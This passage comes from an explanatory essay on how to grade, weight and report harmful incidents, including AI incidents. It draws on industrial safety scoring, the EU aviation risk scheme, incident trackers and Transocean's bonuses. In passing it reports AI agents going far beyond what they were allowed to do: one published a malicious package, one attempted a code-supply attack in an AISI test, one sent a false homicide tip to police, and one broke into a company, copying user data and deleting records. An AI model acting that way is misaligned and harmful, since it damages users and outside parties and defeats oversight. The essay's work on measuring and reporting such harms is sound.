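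However, the points rise much more slowly than the harm they measure. Each level covers costs 10 times higher than the last but earns only three times the points, so a $100 million fire does 1,000 times the damage of a $100,000 fire and scores only 27 times as much. The 15 deaths at Texas City would have earned 27 points, the same as an explosion that killed two workers. This keeps one catastrophe from dominating a company's total, but it also means that 28 one-point events outweigh those 15 deaths if the accident earns no points for other consequences.

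Release size differs from the other categories because it partly measures potential harm. A leak of 27 times the threshold scores 27 points even if nothing ignites and nobody is hurt. An AI scheme could similarly score how far an incident spread. The malicious package that Claude published in another test reached 15 outside systems, and a developer could assign points for that before knowing what damage it did. AISI's case would still score almost nothing, because the maintainer never accepted the code.

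### How aviation grades a close call

European aviation authorities grade an event's potential severity directly. Under EU regulation, the European Risk Classification Scheme must address the event's safety risk "and not its actual outcome". The assessor determines the worst likely accident the event could have led to and how close the event came to causing it.

The method appears in EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* (EASA is the EU's aviation safety agency). The first part of the grade is a letter for the accident that might have happened:

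1. The assessor identifies the most likely type of accident, such as a collision in the air.
2. The assessor estimates how many people could have died, from the size of the aircraft and whether it was near a populated or high-risk area. The bands are none, 1, 2 to 19, 20 to 100, and more than 100.
3. A table converts the two answers into one of six letters. The worst is X, an extreme catastrophe with the potential for a significant number of deaths. S and M are lesser accidents with deaths or injuries, and I covers an accident with a single death, a life-changing injury or substantial damage. E and A are milder still.

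The second part is a number from 9 down to 0 that reflects how much protection was left. EASA describes a sequence of eight safeguards, some built into the aviation system and some that operate during the flight. Each safeguard has a weight, so a strong remaining safeguard improves the grade more than a weak one.

Suppose a controller's mistake brings two airliners, each carrying 180 people, within 30 metres of each other, and a small private plane damages its wheels in a hard landing. The near-collision should get the worse grade, even though only the landing did any damage. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, quotes EASA material in which a serious incident likewise carries more risk than an accident.

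The scheme would translate to AI agents fairly easily. Instead of the aircraft's size, the assessor would consider how many people use the software or data the agent could reach. The safeguards would include permissions, automatic blocks, human approval and the caution of the people the agent contacts. The grades below are rough judgements on this basis.

| Incident | Harm done | Worst likely outcome | What remained to prevent it |
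|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's attack in AISI's test | None found | Malicious code runs on users' computers | A maintainer's review and users' caution |
| False homicide tip to the Philadelphia police | Very little | Detectives waste time or suspect an innocent person | A spam filter and the detectives' own checks |
| Claude Opus 4.7's break-in at a real company | User data copied and records deleted | Similar to the harm done | Very little |

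The third incident clearly did the most harm, but the first may well have had greater potential for harm if many people use the project.

A grade for potential severity depends on how the assessor interprets "likely". Almost any wrong answer from a chatbot could lead to a death, so an assessor who imagined the worst possible outcome would put almost all of them in the top level. The list of safeguards limits this, because the assessor has to explain which ones failed and which remained. Aviation assessors can draw on decades of accident investigations, but nobody has comparable experience of what happens after an agent gets malicious code into a popular project, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about the grade.

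A severity scale is also less useful for distinguishing events if most of them fall in the same category. In 2017, European airlines had 103 accidents and serious incidents above the scheme's cut-off for higher risk and 11 below it. Since 90% were "higher risk", that label alone was little help in deciding what to investigate first.

Even so, adding the scores together gave EASA information that a count of fatal accidents could not. According to another summary from the Flight Safety Foundation, aircraft upset, or loss of control in flight, was the most common type of fatal accident over ten years, with six. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, caused one. Yet runway excursions had the higher total risk score for 2015 and 2016. That score may have been a useful warning about events that had mostly ended well, or the scheme may have overrated them, and a couple of years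 without many fatal accidents is too little data to tell which.

### Thirteen kinds of harm

AI systems cause more kinds of harm than aircraft do. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* grades every case in the AI Incident Database for 13 types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and violations of human rights. Ten come from an earlier list by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the tracker added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each type has five severity levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic. A language model reads the reports and assigns the levels.

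One incident can have 13 different grades. A chatbot that reveals a patient's diagnosis might get a high severity grade for privacy and Negligible for physical injury. According to the tracker, its counts for different types of harm overlap, so adding them would count some incidents several times. Because it grades each incident separately, it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

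The Negligible level includes cases where nobody reported any harm of that type. The AI Incident Database entry for AISI's test mentions no resulting harm, so by the tracker's rules the test should rate Negligible, or close to it, for all 13 types of harm. That is a reasonable grade for harm done, but someone who used the tracker to decide which incidents to investigate would miss one of the most alarming of the year.

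#### How well raters agree

The tracker reports that its language model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but it gives no figure. If the experts often disagree with each other, the model also often disagrees with their consensus.

Even a high rate of agreement can be unimpressive when most incidents are mild. The driverless-car incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* were 44% "Negligible", 52% "Minor" and 4% "Substantial". Two people who assigned those levels at random, in the same proportions, would still agree 47% of the time (0.44² + 0.52² + 0.04²). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

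kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agreed on 70% of these incidents, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.47) ÷ (1 − 0.47), or about 0.43, which is less than halfway from chance agreement to perfect agreement. Raters can also score well overall by agreeing on the mild cases while disagreeing on every severe one. Since the severe cases carry the most weight, a tracker should publish agreement for the top severity levels separately.

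#### Weighted driverless-car incidents

The same study tested how weights affect a trend by assigning 1, 3, 10 and 50 points to four severity levels and applying them to 75 driverless-car incidents from 2014 to 2025.

| Level | Points each | Incidents | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 117 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers found no clear trend in the number of incidents per month (p = 0.775), but the points per month appeared to rise (p = 0.078). They suggest that incidents may be becoming more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for this is weak, because chance could plausibly explain the rise in points. In a different regression, they found a clear rise in the monthly count (p = 0.007), so the count may be rising along with the points.

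The grades, which came from ratings of each incident's impact on national security, are a bigger problem. A Tesla driver died in 2016 while using Autopilot, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but neither incident was rated "Severe" or "Substantial". The three that were involved directions from the Waze app during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. Each of the fatal crashes therefore received at most 3 points, while the allegations against Tesla received 10.

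Both deaths happened in the first half of the period. Raising just these two of the 75 grades from 3 points to 50 would change the trend from a rise of 0.011 points a month to a fall of about 0.005. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings did not capture physical harm, and recommend scales that traffic authorities already use, such as KABCO, which runs from a death (K) to property damage only (O).

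### An invented agent service

With more incidents, the choice of weights can matter even when every grade is correct. In an invented example, a company's agents handle email, files and payments for other businesses, and the company grades each incident by the harm that actually happened. Level 1 is a nuisance, such as a message to the wrong colleague. Level 2 is a limited loss that the customer can repair, level 3 is serious harm to one customer, and level 4 is serious harm to many.

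| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 1, per million tasks | Year 2, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 million | 300 million | | |
| Level 1 | 9,000 | 18,000 | 90 | 60 |
| Level 2 | 300 | 600 | 3 | 2 |
| Level 3 | 10 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Level 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.003 |
| All incidents | 9,310 | 18,661 | 93.1 | 62.2 |

The total rate falls by a third, which is an accurate description of the mild incidents. The rate of serious harm to a single customer doubles. A weighted index combines the levels like this:

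index = (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + w₄n₄) ÷ millions of tasks

Here n is the number of incidents at a level and w is that level's weight. With the process industry's weights of 1, 3, 9 and 27, the index falls from 99.9 to 67.9. With weights of 1, 30, 1,000 and 30,000, it rises from 280 to 420. The company could therefore announce a 32% improvement or a 50% deterioration, depending on the weights, and either figure would be arithmetically correct.

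If each level counts r times as much as the one below it, the index is the same in both years when r² = 300, so r is about 17.3. Anyone who thinks that one level 3 incident is worse than about 17 level 2 incidents, and so on up the scale, should conclude that the service became more harmful per task. With tenfold steps, like those in the CCPS cost bands, the index would still improve, from 130 to 103.

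#### Whether chance could explain the doubling

There were 70 level 3 incidents over the two years. Year 1 had a quarter of the tasks, so if the underlying rate never changed, about 17.5 of the incidents should have fallen in that year. Only 10 did, and the probability of 10 or fewer at a constant rate is about 2.2%.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but still a possible one, because a company that tests four severity levels every year will sometimes find a result this unusual when nothing has changed. The true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to a little over fourfold.

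The calculation assumes that the incidents were independent. If one faulty update caused 20 of the 60 incidents in year 2, and the company counted those 20 as one, the year's total would be 41. If the rate had not changed, a split at least as uneven as 10 and 41 would still occur about a quarter of the time. The faulty update would still have harmed 20 customers, but it would be poor evidence that the service had become more dangerous in general.

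The level 4 incident provides hardly any evidence that such incidents are becoming more common. Year 2 had three-quarters of the tasks, so a single incident had a 75% chance of happening then even if the rate per task had not changed. The company should still investigate it thoroughly.

Grading incidents by potential harm would help here because it gives the company more incidents to count. Suppose the company also found that 50 of the mild incidents in year 1, and 300 in year 2, could credibly have reached level 4. That rate would have doubled from 0.5 to 1 per million tasks, and an increase this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. This would be a much stronger warning than the change from no disasters to one, provided that the assessors applied the same standard in both years.

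### One index or a row for each level

A customer choosing between two agents, or a board deciding whether the year went well, needs a single answer and so has to weigh frequent small harms against rare large ones. If the company publishes only a table of incident counts by severity, each reader will apply their own weights, and many will look only at the total. A weighted index at least makes the weights visible, so that people can argue about them. It can also stop a company from claiming success just because minor incidents, such as misdirected emails, became less frequent.

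Severity levels only put incidents in order. They show that level 3 is worse than level 2, but not how much worse, and adding points assumes that the size of the difference is known. CCPS's weights count three injuries that need more than first aid as equal to one that keeps someone off work, which is a value judgement rather than a measurement.

The weighted sum would estimate total harm if each weight were the average harm at that level, measured in a common unit. For fraud, the unit could be dollars. If level 2 frauds cost $1,000 on average and level 3 frauds cost $50,000, the weights would be 1,000 and 50,000, and the sum would estimate the money lost. A false medical record, a stolen password and a suicide have no such common unit, so an index that covers all three requires contested judgements.

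Sometimes the weights do not matter. The index can also be written using the rate of incidents at or above each level, R:

index = w₁R₁ + (w₂ − w₁)R₂ + (w₃ − w₂)R₃ + (w₄ − w₃)R₄

R₁ is the rate of all incidents, R₂ the rate of those at level 2 or above, and so on. If more severe levels have higher weights, every term in brackets is positive. When all four rates fall, the service has therefore improved under any such weights, and nobody needs to choose a particular set. In the invented service, R₁ fell from 93.1 to 62.2 and R₂ from 3.1 to 2.2, but R₃ doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 and R₄ rose from zero. Whether the service improved then depends on the weights, and a company in this position should say so.

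A single extreme event can also account for a large share of the total. With the steep weights, the one level 4 incident contributes 30,000 of the 126,000 points in year 2. Had it happened in year 1 instead, the index would have fallen 45%, from 580 to 320, rather than rising 50%.

The usual range for a count, twice its square root either way, has a weighted version:

uncertainty in total points ≈ 2 × √(w₁²n₁ + w₂²n₂ + w₃²n₃ + w₄²n₄)

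For year 2, this is about 2% of the total with the flat weights and 49% with the steep ones. Despite including 18,661 incidents, the steep index is about as uncertain as a plain count of 17. Capping the points for any one event would make it steadier by making it less sensitive to the worst harm. A flat index is precise because it mostly measures nuisances, while a steep one measures grave harm but is too noisy to compare from year to year.

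Publishing each level separately avoids this compromise. Readers can see that levels 1 and 2 improved, that level 3 probably got worse, and that level 4 incidents are too rare to judge. They can also apply their own weights. But the report is longer, and a company can still draw attention to whichever row looks best.

Separate rows are also more vulnerable to grading errors at the highest levels. If raters mistakenly put 1 in 1,000 of year 1's level 1 incidents into level 3, they would add 9 to the 10 that belong there. A language model could do the first sorting, but a person should check every incident it places at level 3 or 4, along with a sample of the rest to find grave ones it missed. For the invented service, this would mean about 70 reviews over two years, plus the sample and any false alarms, which is little work for getting the most important rows right.

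Most AI services would do better to report actual harm in a table with a row for each severity level, and potential harm in a separate table. Adding the two together could make one actual disaster count the same as several potential ones. AISI's test would appear near the bottom of the first table and near the top of the second. A company that also wants an index can calculate it from the first table, publish the weights, and show how the result changes with a flatter and a steeper set of weights.

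## What happens when the numbers become targets

A table of incidents is only as reliable as the reports and grades behind it. The people who supply those often have a stake in the result. Once pay, reputation or a regulator's decision depends on a figure, they have a reason to improve the figure whether or not they improve safety. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about targets for the money supply.

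Suppose workers at a factory suffer 100 recordable injuries a year and report 80 of them. The company then offers everyone a bonus if the recorded total falls.

| What changes | Injuries that drop out | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | | 80 |
| Workers keep quiet about injuries they can hide | 10 | 70 |
| Supervisors steer borderline cases towards first aid, which is not recordable | 12 | 58 |
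| Contractors, whose injuries the company does not count, take over the most dangerous job | 8 | 50 |

The total falls by more than a third, but 100 people still get hurt. An auditor who checked the 50 remaining records might find them all correct.

Effort can also shift towards whatever counts, as when the factory pays for better gloves by cutting its inspections of pressure vessels.

### Injuries that nobody reports

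Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* that a worker's own report is the first step towards an official record. Their review found 20 American studies of how often workers skip that step and why.

*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared an official register with an insurer's records and used the overlap to estimate how many injuries were missing from both. The register had 70,063 injuries, the insurer had 44,075, and 31,189 appeared in both. After adjusting for workers' sex, age and country of birth, the researchers estimated that 13,522 injuries were missing, or about one for every six recorded in at least one source. A developer with two monitoring systems can use a similar method to estimate how many incidents both missed.

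Under-reporting was 22.6% among workers in precarious jobs and 15% among those in standard employment. Fear of losing their jobs would explain this difference, although precarious workers may also know less about how to report an injury.

Even deaths at work go unrecorded. A Norwegian study, *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, found that official registers and insurers had both missed fatal injuries, and that inconsistent definitions of "accident" were one of the weaknesses in registration. It also supports the Swedish method, because an estimate from two overlapping registers matched the number of deaths the researchers found by searching four.

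Neither study tested the effect of bonuses. But if workers at a firm went from reporting 85% of their injuries to reporting 68%, the firm's recorded injury rate would fall by a fifth, and managers could easily mistake this for an improvement in safety.

### Transocean's bonuses for 2010

Nine of the 11 people who died on the Deepwater Horizon in 2010 worked for Transocean. The following spring, the company told shareholders that 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, asked for the basis of this claim, and Transocean (2011) replied with the figures.

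Safety made up a quarter of the executives' annual bonus. Half of that depended on the recordable injury rate, and the other half on a "total potential severity rate", in which each incident scored from 1 (first aid) to 30 (death) for how badly it could have hurt someone.

| | Injury rate | Potential severity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target for 2010 | 0.73 | 38.0 |
| Result | 0.74 | 35.35 |
| Payout under the formula | 95.2% | 134.8% |
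| Payout awarded | 0% | 134.8% |

Under the formula, Transocean's executives had earned 115% of their target safety bonus in the year of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Incidents on that rig scored 383 points for potential severity in 113,032 hours of work, a rate of 677.7 per 200,000 hours. But Transocean's roughly 130 other rigs worked 40.2 million hours, so those points raised the fleet's rate only from about 33.5 to 35.35. Without them, the formula would have paid about 159% for potential severity instead of 134.8%. The nine deaths added less than 0.05 to the fleet's injury rate.

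The severity points covered only Transocean's own employees, so the other two deaths added no points. If all the dead had worked for contractors, as at Texas City, none of the deaths would have counted. The scale also had no points for losing the rig or spilling the oil.

The chief executive, Steven Newman, recommended paying nothing for the injury rate, and the board's pay committee agreed. That reduced the safety payout to 67.4% of target, and Newman's safety bonus from $239,232 to $139,378. According to a later letter from Transocean (2011), the committee had paid no safety bonus for 2008, when two employees died, and no bonus of any kind for 2009, when four died. The SEC asked why the committee had been more lenient after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Transocean's reply, that each decision underlined its commitment to continuous improvement, did not explain the difference.

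Dittrick reports in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* that, after a public outcry, the senior executives gave their safety bonuses, more than $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families.

Transocean's letters contain no sign that anyone hid injuries. Even if all the figures were accurate, the bonus rewarded the wrong thing, because both measures covered only injuries to individual workers. The company also used its injury figures to bolster its reputation, telling Congress five weeks after the explosion that its 2009 injury rate had been its best ever, although its pay committee had cancelled that year's bonuses because of the deaths.

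The severity rate also depended on how Transocean assigned points. In 2009 the company stopped taking mitigating factors into account. The reported rate worsened from 34.0 in 2008 to 41.5 in 2009, but the 2008 rate would have been 43.5 under the new method, so the rate had improved slightly. A change in the other direction would have made the rate look better without any real improvement, and could have triggered a bonus.

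### When to tie pay to process safety

Texas City's bonus scheme also did not account for the risk of an explosion. For most of the workforce, cost-cutting determined 50% of the bonus and the recordable injury rate 10%. Senior managers had individual contracts in which health, safety and the environment typically counted for less than 20%, and these contracts included no measure of process safety.

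The Baker panel recommended tying a significant share of refinery managers' and supervisors' pay to process safety goals, along with a significant share of other workers' variable pay. Hopkins, in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, broadly agrees. He notes that BP counted losses of containment at Texas City as they rose by half, and argues that the number did not matter to the company because no senior manager had to answer for it.

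Even a 10% weight seems to have influenced the injury figures. The refinery's reported rate was a third of the industry average, and in 2004 BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce because the rate had improved so much, despite three deaths that year. Hopkins doubts that such bonuses motivate the most senior executives much financially, since they can earn far more from shares, but thinks the bonuses may still affect their reputation and pride.

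Hopkins also warns that tying pay to an indicator gives people a reason to manage the indicator instead of the hazard. The danger is greatest for measures of activity, because people can raise the count by doing the work less thoroughly. A manager with a target for closing safety recommendations can close them carelessly, and one with a target for training can shorten the course. Hopkins advises finding out why a manager missed such a target before cutting anyone's pay, since the cause may be a lack of staff.

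Hopkins thinks equipment failure rates are harder to distort. This is probably true when an instrument records the failure automatically, but it is less convincing for a small leak that a worker can mop up without telling anyone. A bonus for fewer leaks could therefore lead to the same under-reporting as a bonus for fewer injuries.

Managers also need goals they can influence. A personnel manager may be unable to prevent gas leaks but can make sure critical jobs are never left vacant. Hopkins says such goals do not have to be numerical. At one company he studied, the chief executive sets individual objectives for senior managers and judges how fully each has met them.

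For AI developers, this suggests that a bonus for low incident counts would be a mistake, because the easiest way to earn it is to stop looking for incidents. A bonus for the number of transcripts reviewed would encourage skimming. It would be safer to reward a monitor's success at catching violations planted by outsiders, or the repair of known faults once someone else has verified it.

### What AI companies tell investors

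AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to search for, how to grade it and when to publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to a group that has agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. But it is unclear how they use the agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

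Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also report to investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested whether this provides a check. Of 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, they matched 307 to 21 listed American companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three-quarters of the matches. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports to the SEC filed in the 12 months after it.

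| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of them in the other 194. Studies of risk language therefore don't measure whether investors learn about actual incidents. This includes *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which covers more than 30,000 annual filings.

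The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow reported losing about $304 million on its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring cost at Cruise, its robotaxi company. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content. They disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 mildest, but these numbers are too small to show whether severity affects disclosure.

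The result looks fairly reliable, because the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the supposedly undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures that their searches had missed. But it does not show that the companies broke the law. They have to tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's false statement about one person may matter a great deal to that person without affecting the share price. The study also excluded earnings calls and company websites, where companies may have disclosed some of the incidents.

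Securities filings can't serve as an independent check on a developer's incident count. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define "material AI incidents", drawing on its 2023 rule for cyberattacks. That would probably increase disclosure, but companies would still have a reason to argue that an incident fell just below the threshold.

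### Whether searching harder looks worse

A developer that searches its records thoroughly will usually report more incidents than one that does not. In this invented comparison, two companies have the same amount of use:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| True number of incidents | 50 | 200 |
| Share of records searched | 100% | 10%, chosen at random |
| Share of incidents recognised when searched | 80% | 50% |
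| Published count | 40 | 10 |

Company A looks four times worse even though it has a quarter as many incidents. If customers or regulators punish it for the higher reported count, its managers will learn to search less for incidents.

Publishing the search effort corrects the comparison:

estimated incidents = incidents found ÷ (share searched × share recognised)

This gives 40 ÷ (1 × 0.8) = 50 for Company A and 10 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 200 for Company B. The second estimate is rough because it depends on only 10 incidents, but even allowing for chance, the true figure is unlikely to be below about 100. Searching less would no longer help Company B, because it would make the estimate less certain without lowering it on average.

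Measures of search effort can become targets too. A company could raise the share of records searched by checking only the easiest ones properly, or raise the share of violations its monitor recognises by testing it on obvious ones. Adding harmless transcripts would inflate the number scanned, just as it inflates a denominator. An outside body should choose the sample and plant the test violations, and the company should not know in advance what the violations will look like.

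### Protection for people who report

Aviation deals with the fear of punishment by protecting people who report their own mistakes. In the best-known American scheme, reports go to NASA rather than to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

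The FAA also has at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, controllers, technicians and other workers, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The paper cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA's systems. But a pilot who hits a bird has done nothing wrong and has little reason to hide it, so reporting of pilots' own errors could be much less complete.

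For AI, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also proposes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggests that approved auditors could help detect it.

Protecting individual employees from punishment for mistakes they report makes more sense than protecting companies. An engineer who admits to leaving a test environment connected to the internet risks their career and gains little from the mistake. The company may have saved money by not checking the connection, and protecting it from every consequence would let it keep those savings.

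### Outside investigators and stored records

Outside investigators can check a developer's account of an incident. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. The arrangement helped before the investigation began, because Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing the data.

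A developer that volunteers for an investigation can set its limits, and a less willing developer can refuse one. Investigating four known incidents also doesn't check whether there were only four. GovAI wants investigations of serious cases to be mandatory, and it wants regulators to check afterwards that developers have made the repairs they promised. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill from July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

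Investigators also need developers to keep their records. Anthropic discovered several of its 2026 incidents only months later, and could not have found them by searching if it had deleted transcripts after 30 days. A developer could therefore lower its future incident count by keeping transcripts for less time, and describe the change as a privacy measure.

Privacy is still a concern, because stored conversations may include medical details or suicidal thoughts. One compromise would be to keep records of agents' actions on outside systems for at least a year and delete ordinary conversations sooner unless someone has flagged them. The earlier deletion would make slow, subtle harms in chatbot conversations harder to investigate.

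### Measures that check each other

Publishing several measures makes manipulation harder if a trick that improves one of them makes another look worse:

| Way to lower the incident count | Figure that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| Search fewer records | Share of records searched |
| Use a weaker monitor | Share of planted violations it catches |
| Grade incidents as milder | Disagreement with outside graders on a random sample |
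| Discourage staff from reporting | Share of incidents that outsiders found first |
| Relabel incidents in public use as test events | Number of incidents in the testing total |

The measures need to come from different sources. Transocean's bonus had two safety measures, but both were based on incidents involving people on its rigs, so neither would have revealed that a well was badly sealed. If a developer's own staff produce all five figures in the table, they can distort all five. Outsiders should control at least the planted violations and the second grading.

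### What protection costs the people harmed

A family whose child took a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice may want to know what the developer knew and when. If the developer's report is confidential and a court cannot use it, the family may lose its best evidence. A company could also report a flaw quickly, gain legal protection, and then fix it slowly.

Lawsuits can reveal facts that a confidential scheme would keep private. After the Texas City explosion, the head of the refinery testified that he believed a site could not have both good injury figures and poor process safety. *Thinking about process safety indicators* quotes this testimony, which is some of the clearest evidence of how the injury rate misled BP.

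But victims also lose when nobody reports incidents. The Norwegian study suggests that some bereaved families may have missed out on compensation because registers had no record of the death. A harsh system that receives few reports may therefore do less for victims than a lenient one that receives many.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* suggests separate systems for learning and accountability, because the two often require opposite designs. The learning system could collect confidential reports from companies and their staff, while the other took complaints from the public and could prompt a regulator to audit the company. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* also favours combining several reporting routes, with an independent outside body to receive the reports. Engineers would have to trust the separation, since they will stop reporting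 if a confidential report later appears in a disciplinary hearing.

The best compromise is probably to protect the report but not the underlying facts. A court could not use an engineer's confidential account, but a victim could still obtain the original transcripts and sue. As in aviation, protection should cover near misses and honest mistakes, but not serious harm. Developers should be required to report serious harm to the regulator and tell the people affected. The penalty for concealment should be large enough that a developer is worse off hiding an incident than admitting it.
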